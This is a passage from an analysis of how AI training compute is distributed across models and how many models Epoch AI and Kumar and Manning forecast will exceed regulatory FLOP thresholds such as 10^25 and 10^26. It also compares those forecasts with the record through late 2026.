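If a regulator's threshold is within one order of magnitude of the largest run, varying k across its whole range changes the count by less than a tenth, so the regulator needs a good estimate of s and can almost ignore the shape. If the threshold is a thousand times smaller than the largest run, the count could be 27 or 153, depending on the shape.

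Laws usually apply to every model above the threshold, however, not only to those from one year, and combining years changes the shape of the distribution. Suppose each year's runs are log-uniform with s = 20%, and the largest run has grown fivefold a year to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In the latest year alone, 20 runs exceed 10^25 FLOP and 43 exceed 10^23, a twofold difference. Across all years, 35 exceed 10^25 and 135 exceed 10^23, a fourfold difference, because the older years contribute mainly smaller runs. The combined list might therefore look like a power law with α of about 0.3, although no single year follows one.

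A slope near 1 does not rule out a lognormal either. In the earlier example of 100 lognormal runs, the largest would typically be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The best-fitting straight line through that distribution's compute shares, plotted over four orders of magnitude, would have a slope of about 0.92, which is inside Kumar and Manning's range. But the points would follow a curve, because the compute in runs up to a given size would fall threefold over the first order of magnitude below the largest run and 43-fold over the fourth. The straightness of Kumar and Manning's plots is therefore better evidence against a lognormal than the slope is, but they judged it by eye.

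### Epoch's histogram

Epoch AI projected model counts using a histogram of past data rather than a formula for the distribution. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against release date for notable models from 2010 to 2024, then measured how far each model was above or below the line (its residual). It shifted and rescaled the residuals so that the largest run equalled 1, and used a histogram of them as the distribution for future years.

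The histogram has a few models close to the largest run and many far below it, a pattern Epoch calls "heavy-tailed". Epoch expected competition and access to chips to change how many models would be near the top, so it let the number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute vary separately. It reshaped the histogram to match each assumed number while keeping the total number of models the same, then drew random samples to count how many models would exceed a threshold.

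This approach can reproduce bends and bumps that none of the three formulas allows, and combining 15 years gives it far more models than any single year provides. It also counts every model equally, whereas Kumar and Manning's curve adds up compute, so a run of 10^23 FLOP affects their curve only a hundredth as much as one of 10^25. Epoch's histogram therefore gives more weight to smaller models, so it is also distorted more when those models are missing from the data.

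Combining the years also assumes that the distribution has the same shape in each year. Epoch found no clear trend in the shape, but it varied widely from year to year. When Epoch replaced the combined histogram with the one for 2010 or 2017, two years with very different shapes, the projected counts differed by up to a factor of two. This effect was larger than that of Epoch's uncertainty about chip efficiency or the length of training runs.

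### How a formal test works

Many distributions look straight on logarithmic axes, so a straight plot cannot establish that the data follow a power law. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) plotted three artificial samples of 100 points each, drawn from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three looked roughly straight. Clauset and his colleagues recommend a three-step test.

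The first step is to fit the power law. Real data usually follow one only above some minimum size, so the analyst has to estimate both that minimum, x_min, and the exponent. For the n observations above a given minimum, the best estimate of the exponent is:

α = n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

The estimated exponent α has a standard error of about α/√n. Clauset and colleagues use a different convention, in which the exponent is larger by 1. The analyst tries many minimum sizes and keeps the one whose fitted curve is closest to the data, as measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. To find this distance, the analyst compares the share of observations below each size in the data with the share in the fitted curve, and takes the largest gap.

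The second step tests whether the remaining gap is larger than chance would produce. The analyst generates a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each and measures the gap. If no more than 10% of the artificial data sets have a larger gap than the real data, the analyst rejects the power law. Passing this test shows only that a power law is plausible.

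In the third step, the analyst compares the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal, one at a time, by calculating how probable the observed data would be under each distribution. The ratio of the two probabilities shows which distribution fits better, and a further calculation shows whether the difference is large enough to trust. Often it is not, and the test is inconclusive.

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that researchers had suspected of following power laws, from city populations to earthquakes. They rejected the power law for seven. Among the other 17, only the frequency of words in *Moby Dick* gave convincing support for a power law over every alternative. They could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24, and concluded that a power law and a lognormal are "extremely difficult" to tell apart without a very large data set.

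### Why the test is weak for training runs

No one appears to have published a formal test comparing the candidate distributions on training compute data. When Epoch AI released its projections in May 2025, it knew of only one other detailed analysis of how many models would exceed compute thresholds. Neither Epoch nor Kumar and Manning reported such a test.

A test on the existing data probably wouldn't settle the question, mainly because there are too few large runs. In Clauset and colleagues' simulations, samples of up to 100 observations were too small to distinguish a power law from a lognormal or even an exponential. Their rules of thumb are at least 50 observations to estimate the exponent and about 1,000 in the tail to locate the minimum size above which the power law holds. Kumar and Manning's 296 models amount to about 42 a year, and Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP had 33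 entries in mid-2025.

Even if the power law is correct, 33 runs would not determine its exponent well. An estimate of 0.5 would have a standard error of 0.09, so the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.67. Lowering the threshold by a factor of 100 would then multiply the count by between 4.5 and 22.

The standard estimate is also misleading when the distribution has a ceiling. If runs are log-uniform between 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the formula for α gives about 0.5, although the true value is zero. The formula assumes there is no ceiling, so the absence of runs above it raises the estimate. Clauset and colleagues note that distributions this flat need a different estimator with an explicit upper limit. A power law with a cutoff fits almost half of their 24 data sets clearly better than one without, so any test on training runs should include a power law with a cutoff.

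Errors in the compute estimates also make the distribution's shape harder to identify. For a pure power law, random errors raise the number of runs counted above a threshold but leave the exponent unchanged. If there is a ceiling on run size, however, overestimates place some runs above it, so the estimated distribution tails off gradually, like a lognormal, instead of ending sharply.

More powerful tests exist for larger samples. *Gibrat's law for cities* (2009) re-examined American city sizes, which earlier work had described as lognormal. Only 0.6% of the cities were in the upper tail, so the earlier test had mostly measured the fit in the middle of the distribution. A test designed to distinguish a power law from a lognormal supported a power law for roughly the 1,000 largest cities. There are far fewer training runs than that in the upper tail.

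### What selection does to the shape

A larger sample would not be enough if it left out the same kinds of models. For example, earlier studies of company sizes had found a lognormal distribution among American companies listed on the stock market. Axtell compared a database of these companies with the US census. The database had 4,267 companies with at least 500 employees but only 149 with five to nine, while the census had about 16,000 and one million. Small companies rarely list their shares, so most were missing from the database, which created the lognormal's thin lower end. With all companies included, the distribution was close to a power law over its whole range.

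Few small models meet Epoch's notability criteria, so Epoch's list of notable models could look lognormal or log-uniform even if the number of all models rose steadily toward smaller sizes.

The shape of the distribution can also differ between populations. In *Re-examination of the size distribution of firms*, Kaizoji, Iyetomi and Ikeda analysed company accounts from 1995 to 2003 and found a roughly lognormal distribution in the United States but a power law among the largest companies in Japan. Similarly, language models and biology models, or American and Chinese developers, may not share one distribution. The combined data might fit no standard formula even if each group did.

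With enough data, researchers may reject all the candidate distributions and still find them useful as approximations. *Zipf's law in the distribution of Brazilian firm size* (2024) tested Brazilian companies from 1996 to 2020. In most cases it rejected both an exact power law and an exact lognormal, yet both were close to the actual numbers in each size class. For a threshold near the largest runs, any of the three shapes is adequate if it matches the known counts. For a much lower threshold, a regulator would learn more by searching for the missing models, as Axtell did with small companies, than by testing the incomplete list again.

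## How the distribution has moved since 2017

The three candidate shapes describe training runs at one moment, but the distribution moves upward every year. The largest run can grow, which shifts the whole distribution upward if other developers keep pace with the leader. More runs can come close to the largest in size, which adds runs only at the upper end. The total number of runs can also rise, which adds runs at every size.

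These changes have happened at very different speeds. Epoch AI fitted a growth rate to each, using counts that go back to 2010.

| What is growing | Rate per year | Growth over six years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest run | 4.6-fold | About 9,500-fold |
| Notable models with a compute estimate | 18% | 2.7-fold |
| Notable models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute | 11% (weak trend) | 1.9-fold |

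Since 2017, then, the distribution has mostly slid upward. The number of runs has changed little by comparison.

### Growth of the largest run

Most estimates put growth in the compute used for the largest training runs at fourfold to fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth for leading language models, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. The difference compounds, so five years of growth would multiply compute by about 1,000 at the low end of that interval and by almost 8,000 at the high end.

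Developers achieved this growth by buying more and better chips and running them for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training and warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. GPT-4 and xAI's Grok-3 trained for roughly 100 days, and Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months. Going from 100 days to nine months would multiply compute by 2.7, which is only eight months of growth at the usual rate.

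The annual rate is also an average of uneven yearly changes. In the records that Kumar and Manning used, the size of the year's largest run fell from 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 (Gemini Ultra) to an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 in 2024 (OpenAI's GPT-4o). It then rose 13-fold in 2025, when xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Training compute seems to have grown about as fast for smaller notable models as for the largest ones. Kumar and Manning found that the total compute of all recorded runs grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while the split between large and small runs hardly changed. This stability may partly come from gaps in the data, because models far below the frontier are less likely to meet Epoch's criteria for notability. Developers still train small models, so the distribution of all runs has probably widened as the largest runs have grown.

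### How many runs come close to the largest

If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, today's largest run will be a tenth the size of the new largest after about 18 months. The number of runs within a factor of ten of the largest therefore depends on how quickly other developers scale up their own runs after each new record.

Kumar and Manning counted new notable models at three distances from the largest one.

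| Year | Within a factor of 3 | Within a factor of 10 | Within a factor of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 2021 | 4 | 19 | 27 |
| 2022 | 5 | 16 | 22 |
| 2023 | 5 | 11 | 17 |

The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run almost tripled in 2021, the year after GPT-3, and then fell for two years. Plausibly, many developers caught up with GPT-3, and GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra then left most of them behind. But the counts are so small that chance alone would produce swings this large about one time in ten, even if the true average had been 13 models in every year. The number within a factor of three barely changed.

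Epoch AI's 11% trend is no more reliable. Epoch calls it weak and considers the historical median of three models a reasonable prediction for any year. If the trend continues, it reaches 11 models in 2030, which implies about five in 2023, less than half of Kumar and Manning's count for that year. Some of the gap may arise because Epoch removes fine-tuned versions of the same model before counting.

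The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run also rises when the largest run stops growing. Kumar and Manning's model gives a median of 31 such models for 2024, when the yearly maximum did not grow, and 14 to 16 for each year from 2025 to 2028, when they assume that growth resumes. A year may therefore have many runs near the top because the largest run did not grow, even if the number of companies that can afford large runs has not changed.

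### The total number of runs

The number of notable models with a compute estimate grows by 18% a year, doubling about every four years, and was 44 in 2023. Epoch AI's count of all notable base models, including those with unknown compute, has grown by 12% a year since 2010 and was 70 in 2023.

Even the form of the growth is uncertain. A straight line, with the annual count rising by three or four models each year, fits the data from 2010 to 2024 slightly better than steady percentage growth does, but percentage growth fitted better when Epoch AI extended the data back to 2000. By 2030, the straight line gives 68 models a year and 18% growth gives 162.

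Epoch AI also has some direct evidence that delays in adding models to the database are the main cause of the slight fall in the recorded number since 2021. In a copy of the database from a year earlier, the decline began in an earlier year, as expected if recent years always look emptier until researchers fill them in. If the whole decline is an artefact, the 25% annual growth from 2010 to 2021 is a better guide.

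### The largest run's share of compute

The largest run's share of the compute used by all runs recorded in a year depends on both its size and how many other runs come close to it. That share was 46% in 2020 (GPT-3), 15% in 2022 (Google's Minerva 540B), about 37% in 2023 (Gemini Ultra), and about 10% in 2024 (GPT-4o).

Kumar and Manning interpret the share as a measure of how concentrated the top of the market is. If the largest run uses half of a year's training compute, at most two runs of that size can take place that year, and if it uses 5%, at most 20 can. By this reasoning, the limit was two in 2020, six in 2022, two in 2023 and ten in 2024.

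These are upper limits. The number of competitors can be much lower, because one company may carry out several large runs in a year or the remaining compute may be spread over many medium-sized models. Still, the share tracks the number of runs near the top reasonably well. If every order of magnitude has the same number of runs, the formula from the previous section gives five runs within a factor of ten of the largest for 2020, 15 for 2022 and six for 2023. Kumar and Manning counted seven, 16 and 11. Their 2023 count may be higher than the formula's because they compare each new model with the largest existing one, and most models that year came out before Gemini Ultra.

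A straight line through the shares for 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024 slopes downward, which would suggest growing competition, but with only four values, chance would produce a fit at least that close about three times in ten. Adding the earlier years does not help much, because Kumar and Manning had only six or seven yearly values in all, and they set aside 2018, when a single image model, ResNet-101, accounted for 78%. They also removed the AlphaGo family of game-playing systems as outliers.

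Each yearly value depends heavily on one model. If the estimate for Gemini Ultra were three times too high, GPT-4 would be the largest run of 2023 and the share would drop from 37% to 21%. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, and a delay until January would have lowered the 2023 share to 25%. The 2024 figure is even less reliable because Kumar and Manning considered that year's records incomplete and set the share to match GPT-4o.

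Kumar and Manning nevertheless expect more developers to train at the largest scale, and their forecast reflects this. For 2025 to 2028 they draw the share from a distribution with a median of about 16%, whereas a uniform distribution between 5% and 50% would have a median of 27.5%. This is a judgement about where the industry is going, and the historical shares neither confirm nor contradict it.

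### OpenAI's smaller run in 2025

In February 2025, Grok-3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, the same month. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that summer, used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. No earlier model in OpenAI's main series had been smaller than its predecessor.

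Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains why this surprised people. Each whole-number GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, so GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that such a run would take at least 200,000, probably more. OpenAI would have had to commit about half its chips to one model for three months, when it also needed them for experiments and serving customers.

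The expected hundredfold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was faster than the industry's trend. A hundredfold increase every three years equals 4.6-fold growth a year, but GPT-5 came out less than two and a half years after GPT-4. In You's view, a hundredfold increase every two years was unrealistic because it would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year.

GPT-4.5 had also disappointed OpenAI. You believes the company considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Meanwhile, researchers had found they could improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, such as mathematical questions with known answers, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. For a time, this gave gains comparable to those from larger pre-training runs at a small fraction of the cost.

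The reversal affected OpenAI more than the frontier as a whole. If training compute had grown 4.6-fold a year from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, it would have reached about 7 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, only a little less. However, the connection between a model's rank by compute and its rank by ability changed. According to Transformer, evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, although those models were smaller.

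Reinforcement learning saved compute only temporarily. The compute it used grew so fast that it began to approach that of pre-training, and Epoch AI's researchers thought this growth could not last much more than a year. As the two converge, figures for pre-training alone become less useful, because a model trained with equal amounts of each has used twice the compute of its pre-training run.

### Compute that does not go into final runs

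A company's largest run can shrink while its total compute grows, because final training runs are only one use of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that most of the compute OpenAI used for research in 2024 went into experiments and other work outside the final runs of its released models. Josh You told the publication Transformer that the leading companies put a lot of compute into testing which training methods work best. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said such tests are essential before a company commits to a long and expensive run.

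Serving customers takes another large part of the compute. Transformer cites an estimate that OpenAI uses 44% of its compute for this inference, which leaves little more than half for all training and experiments.

Researchers' estimates of the share of the industry's AI compute that goes to training vary widely. Kumar and Manning cite a forecast by Romeo Dean in which training takes about 40% of AI compute in 2024, and a model from Epoch AI in which it takes 90%. They suggest that Epoch's figure may include experiments. For their own forecast, they assume that 40% goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

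How companies divide their compute affects the growth of training runs, even if they buy chips at a steady rate. Kumar and Manning expect total AI compute to grow about 4.1-fold a year, but they assume the share used for training falls from 40% to 30% in 2027, so training compute grows only 3.1-fold that year. Conversely, a company that moves chips from experiments into one final run can produce a much larger model without buying more chips.

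### The largest run in late 2026

The newest estimate for a leading model is that training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took nearly 10^27 operations, more than 50 million times as many as GPT-1 needed in 2018. These figures appear in Bhatia's *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), an article first published in the New York Times. They are based on estimates from Epoch AI, according to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). If those estimates are right, Astra used about twice as much compute as Grok 4.

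OpenAI has not published its own figure. It said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, in its largest training run so far (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). A 100-day run on 100,000 chips would reach 10^27 FLOP if each chip performed about 1,160 trillion operations per second. That is 2.9 times the speed Meta achieved with its H100 chips, but it is plausible for the newer Blackwell chips, especially with lower-precision arithmetic. The chip count is therefore consistent with the estimate, although the length of the run is unknown.

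The table below compares Astra with other indications of how large a run could have been by then. The chip-based calculations assume a 100-day run at the speed Meta reached with H100s.

| Basis | FLOP | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Estimate for a known run |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Nearly 10^27 | Estimate for a known run |
| 100,000 chips at H100 speed | 3.5 × 10^26 | Inferred from chips, probably too low for Astra |
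| Largest known data centre, equal to about 700,000 H100s | 2.4 × 10^27 | Inferred from chips, not a known run |
| Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 to September 2026 | 3.3 × 10^27 | Extrapolation |

Astra is less than a third of the size the trend predicts. Either growth has slowed since Grok 4, or a larger run exists with no published estimate. A slowdown would fit OpenAI's history, in which training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about threefold a year between GPT-4 and Astra.

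The supply of chips also points to slower growth. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The record for the largest single data centre has risen at the same pace since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest training run can grow faster than this only if it uses a rising share of the chips or lasts longer. Its share could still rise for some time, because most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, according to Epoch AI.

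Spending suggests a smaller slowdown, or none. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing every year, as Epoch AI projected in 2025, their compute is growing about 5.2-fold and 3.9-fold a year. Both figures include experiments and inference, so they don't show how much compute goes into a single run.

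You's earlier prediction was that no new pre-training run would reach 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Astra may not contradict this, because Bhatia's number covers all of its training and could include a lot of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions "big bets" on both stages but does not say how the compute was divided.

Larger runs are already possible. PC Gamer reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said 400,000 more chips were planned for OpenAI. If those chips were as fast as Astra's, a run on all of them lasting as long as Astra's would use up to four times as much compute. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have capacity for over 225 GPT-4-sized runs each month by the end of 2027. That site could complete a run of about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

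There is less evidence about how many runs come close to Astra. A commenter in the forum thread *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* guesses that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, used 10 to 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, or about 2 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Both would then be within a factor of ten of Astra, as would Grok 4. The threshold for that is about 10^26 FLOP, which no model in Epoch AI's data had exceeded before February 2025.

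## How many models will exceed a fixed threshold

As training runs grow, more models exceed a fixed threshold. Gemini Ultra, the largest run of 2023, used about five times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10^27 FLOP, the largest run is now about 100 times the threshold, and every model between the threshold and that size is covered. In spring 2025, Kumar and Manning published a forecast of how many models would exceed the threshold, and Epoch AI published its own about a month later. Both forecasts counted models, not companies.

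### Why the count accelerates

The formula ln(M/T)/s, derived earlier from a log-uniform distribution, gives the number of new runs above a threshold T in one year, where M is the largest run and s is its share of that year's compute. Suppose the largest run grows by the same factor g every year and s stays constant. The annual count then rises by the same amount each year:

ln(g) / s

If g is 4.6 and s is 20%, each year has 7.6 more runs above the threshold than the year before. Laws usually cover older models as well as new ones, so the annual counts add up. At the end of the nth year after the largest run reaches the threshold, the total is:

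(ln(g) / s) × n(n + 1) / 2

The total therefore rises roughly with the square of time.

| Years since the largest run reached the threshold | New runs that year | Total | Total compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | – |
| 2 | 15 | 23 | 3× |
| 3 | 23 | 46 | 2× |
| 4 | 31 | 76 | 1.7× |
| 5 | 38 | 114 | 1.5× |

Each year adds more runs than the last, but the percentage growth keeps falling. Epoch AI's projections show the same pattern. Its median forecast for models above 10^26 FLOP is 10 by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The formula 10t², where t is the number of years since the start of 2025, gives similar counts of 10, 40, 90 and 250.

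Raising the threshold mostly delays the growth in the number of models above it. In the example above, a threshold ten times higher delays the whole curve by 18 months. Epoch's median projection is similar. Models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year after the first ones above 10^26, and their number passes 100 by 2030.

The growth rate of the largest run matters less than one might expect, because the formula uses only the logarithm of that rate. If runs grew 3.3-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold, the annual count would rise 22% more slowly. Halving the largest run's share would make the count rise twice as fast.

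The square law holds only if runs are equally common in every order of magnitude (k = 1 in Kumar and Manning's notation). If smaller runs are more common, the annual count eventually grows by a factor of g^(1−k) each year. With g = 4.6, this growth is about 17% a year for k = 0.9 and more than 100% a year for k = 0.5.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning start from a total amount of compute and work out how many models it would produce. Their method has four steps:

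1. Project total AI compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year.
2. Assign part of it to training released models: 40% in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Divide that part among size classes, using a value of k close to 1 and a randomly drawn share for the largest run, with a median of about 16%.
4. Draw individual models from the size classes and count those above each threshold.

Repeating the procedure with different random values produces a range of outcomes. By the end of 2028, Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval), with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90% interval), with a median of 81. For the end of 2026, their median estimates are 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26.

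The formula can reproduce these medians fairly closely without simulation. GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP was about 10% of the training compute that Kumar and Manning assumed for 2024, which makes the total about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. In the table, this total grows at their rates, and the largest run uses 16% of each year's total.

| Year | Total training compute (FLOP) | Largest run (FLOP) | New runs above 10^25 | New runs above 10^26 |
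|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 20.1 | 5.7 |
| 2026 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 28.9 | 14.5 |
| 2027 | 2.0 × 10^28 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 35.9 | 21.5 |
| 2028 | 8.1 × 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 44.8 | 30.4 |

About 17 runs had already exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, if the formula is right for that year. Adding them gives 66 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026 and 147 by the end of 2028. The totals above 10^26 are 20 and 72. All four totals are 11–16% below the published medians, probably because Kumar and Manning's method of converting compute into model counts gives slightly higher counts than the formula.

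Kumar and Manning also applied their method to 2020 through 2023 and compared the results with the recorded counts. This is a weak test of forecasting ability because the same years helped them choose k. It can show that a simple rule for dividing compute reproduces the records, but not that the rule will keep working. As the earlier check on 2023 showed, the formula works well near the largest run but predicts too few models far below it.

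### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI works in the opposite direction. It first projects how many notable models there will be, then assigns each one an amount of compute. It uses six inputs, and three of them determine the size of the largest run:

- **Investment:** the cost of buying the chips, servers and networking for the largest computing cluster, about $3 billion at the start of 2025.
- **Price-performance:** how much computing each dollar buys, which improves about 1.3-fold a year.
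- **Duration:** how long the largest run lasts, starting at 100 days and at first growing by about 13% a year.

The starting values give a training run of a realistic size. Epoch estimates that an H100 costs $24,000 to $48,000, including its share of the servers and networking. At a price of $36,000 per chip, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. If each performs 400 trillion operations per second, they complete 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch estimates that training Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

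The other three inputs are the total number of notable models each year, the number within a factor of ten of the largest run, and the histogram of past run sizes described earlier, from which Epoch draws its sample of models.

Epoch built three scenarios by changing investment and the two model counts.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
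| Notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, within a factor of 10 of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building, then stop increasing investment because AI progress disappoints. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect widespread automation, and many developers can afford runs near the largest size. The range from 61 to 528 is not a confidence interval. Epoch combined low investment with a high concentration of compute to find the lowest plausible count, though it says the two would not necessarily occur together.

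Some inputs rest on judgement. In March 2025, Epoch asked 13 of its staff to forecast investment in 2028 and the number of models near the top in 2027, and its scenarios roughly match their average answers. For the aggressive scenario, it chose the share of models near the top partly to agree with the staff's average 90th-percentile forecast from July 2024, which was 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026.

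Epoch also checked whether the world could supply enough electricity for all these runs. Its first median scenario needed too much in 2030, so Epoch cut the cost of the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion. The revised scenario needs around 50 gigawatts for training in 2030, about half of the 100 gigawatts Epoch expected to be available for all AI. The aggressive scenario needs 700 gigawatts even after a similar cut. That matches the highest outside projection Epoch found for total AI power demand, and nearly all of that power would have to go to training. Epoch considers this plausible but unlikely, so 528 models is close to a physical upper limit.

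Epoch tested its method by using only data up to 2022 to forecast the number of new models in 2024, then comparing the forecast with the recorded number. Across the four highest compute thresholds, the forecast was off by five models on average. With data only up to 2019, before GPT-3, the average error was 8.5 models.

Epoch takes this as some assurance that its projections are roughly right. But an error of five is large at the top of the distribution, where Kumar and Manning's records show only four new models above 10^25 FLOP and 11 above 10^24 in 2023. Both tests also used 2024 as the target year, when the database was still missing some models. For these tests, Epoch extrapolated past growth in training compute instead of deriving it from investment, chips and duration, so the tests don't cover that half of the method.

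### Which assumptions matter most

Epoch AI varied one input at a time to see how much each one affected the projected number of models above 10^26 FLOP. In the first years, the number of models close in size to the largest run matters a great deal, because only those models exceed 10^26 FLOP. By 2030 it hardly matters, because the largest run will be so far above 10^26 FLOP that most models over the threshold will be much smaller than it. The total number of notable models becomes more important as 10^26 FLOP goes from an exceptional amount of training compute to an average one.

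Epoch's trend gives 61 notable models with known compute in 2025 and 18% more each year, or about 440 in total from 2025 to 2029. In the median scenario, 235 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, which is more than half of that total. Epoch's method limits the count to the number of notable models, however much companies spend, while Kumar and Manning's method has no such limit because more compute always produces more models.

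In Epoch's analysis, chip efficiency and the duration of runs have little effect on how many models exceed the threshold. Uncertainty about them changes the estimated size of the largest run by a factor of 3 to 10, whereas investment in 2030 differs 33-fold between the conservative and aggressive scenarios. Investment matters less than the total number of models or the shape of the size distribution.

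The next table repeats the calculation above, changing one of Kumar and Manning's assumptions at a time to show which matter most.

| Assumption | Total above 10^25 by end of 2028 | Total above 10^26 by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 147 | 72 |
| AI compute grows 3.3-fold a year, not 4.1-fold | 133 | 59 |
| AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 116 | 41 |
| Largest run takes 32% of compute, not 16% | 91 | 45 |
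| Largest run takes 8% | 242 | 110 |
| k = 0.6, not 1 | 331 | 102 |

The largest run's share is the main source of uncertainty. Doubling or halving it changes the number of models above 10^25 FLOP from 147 to 91 or 242, a range that covers most of Kumar and Manning's 90% interval. As shown earlier, this share has varied by more than that within a few years and has no reliable trend.

The value of k matters mainly for the lower threshold. When Kumar and Manning gave smaller runs more compute, with k between 0.5 and 0.7, their median number of models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 rose from 165 to 359. Most of the extra models arrive late. With k = 0.6, the number of new models above 10^25 FLOP is 25 in 2025, compared with 20 in the baseline, and 155 in 2028, compared with 45. By 2028, the largest run is over a thousand times the threshold, so the forecast depends on a part of the distribution where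 the records are incomplete.

More recent data suggest that 4.1-fold growth in AI compute was too high. Emberson puts growth in the world's total capacity at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will slow toward it. The slower growth reduces the projected number of models above 10^25 FLOP by about a fifth and the number above 10^26 by more than two-fifths.

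A shortage of chips is unlikely to limit the number of large runs, however. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. At the speed Meta reached with its H100s, that capacity could have performed about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP during 2025, around seven times the total calculated above for all developers' released models. OpenAI had only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Companies could therefore train many more models above 10^26 FLOP than in either forecast if they moved chips from experiments and serving customers to final training runs.

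The two forecasts are close for the end of 2026, with Kumar and Manning's median at 24 models above 10^26 FLOP and Epoch's at 30. They diverge after that. Epoch's median reaches 80 by the start of 2028, a year before Kumar and Manning's reaches 81. By the end of 2028, Epoch's median is around 150, near the top of Kumar and Manning's range.

The difference comes partly from growth rates, since Epoch's largest run grows faster and its number of models rises every year. The shape of the distribution probably matters more. Epoch's histogram has many models one or two orders of magnitude below the largest run, whereas Kumar and Manning spread them evenly. In Epoch's median scenario, about 50 models cross 10^26 FLOP during 2027, but Epoch's trend puts only about eight within a factor of ten of the largest run. Nearly all the others are below that range, where a k close to 1 would give far fewer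 models.

### The record so far

Both forecasts should be testable by December 2026. Kumar and Manning's assumptions imply a largest run of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and 1.0 × 10^27 in 2026. Grok 4 is estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27, so those assumptions have held up well for 2026. Astra is smaller than Epoch's median growth rate would suggest.

The number of models is much harder to check.

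| Forecast | Median | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: above 10^26 by the start of 2026 | 10 | 3 models with estimates |
| Epoch AI: above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | 30 | 4 models with estimates so far |
| Kumar and Manning: above 10^26 by the end of 2026 | 24 | 4 models with estimates so far |
| Kumar and Manning: above 10^25 by the end of 2026 | 77 | 33 models in mid-2025 |

The latest full public list of models above 10^25 FLOP is the one Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025. It has 33 models, with an uncertainty range of 23 to 55. The calculation gives about 27 for that date, which is within the range. Reaching the forecast of 77 by the end of 2026 would take another 44 models in 18 months. That is about 29 a year, roughly double the average of about 15 a year between GPT-4's release and the list.

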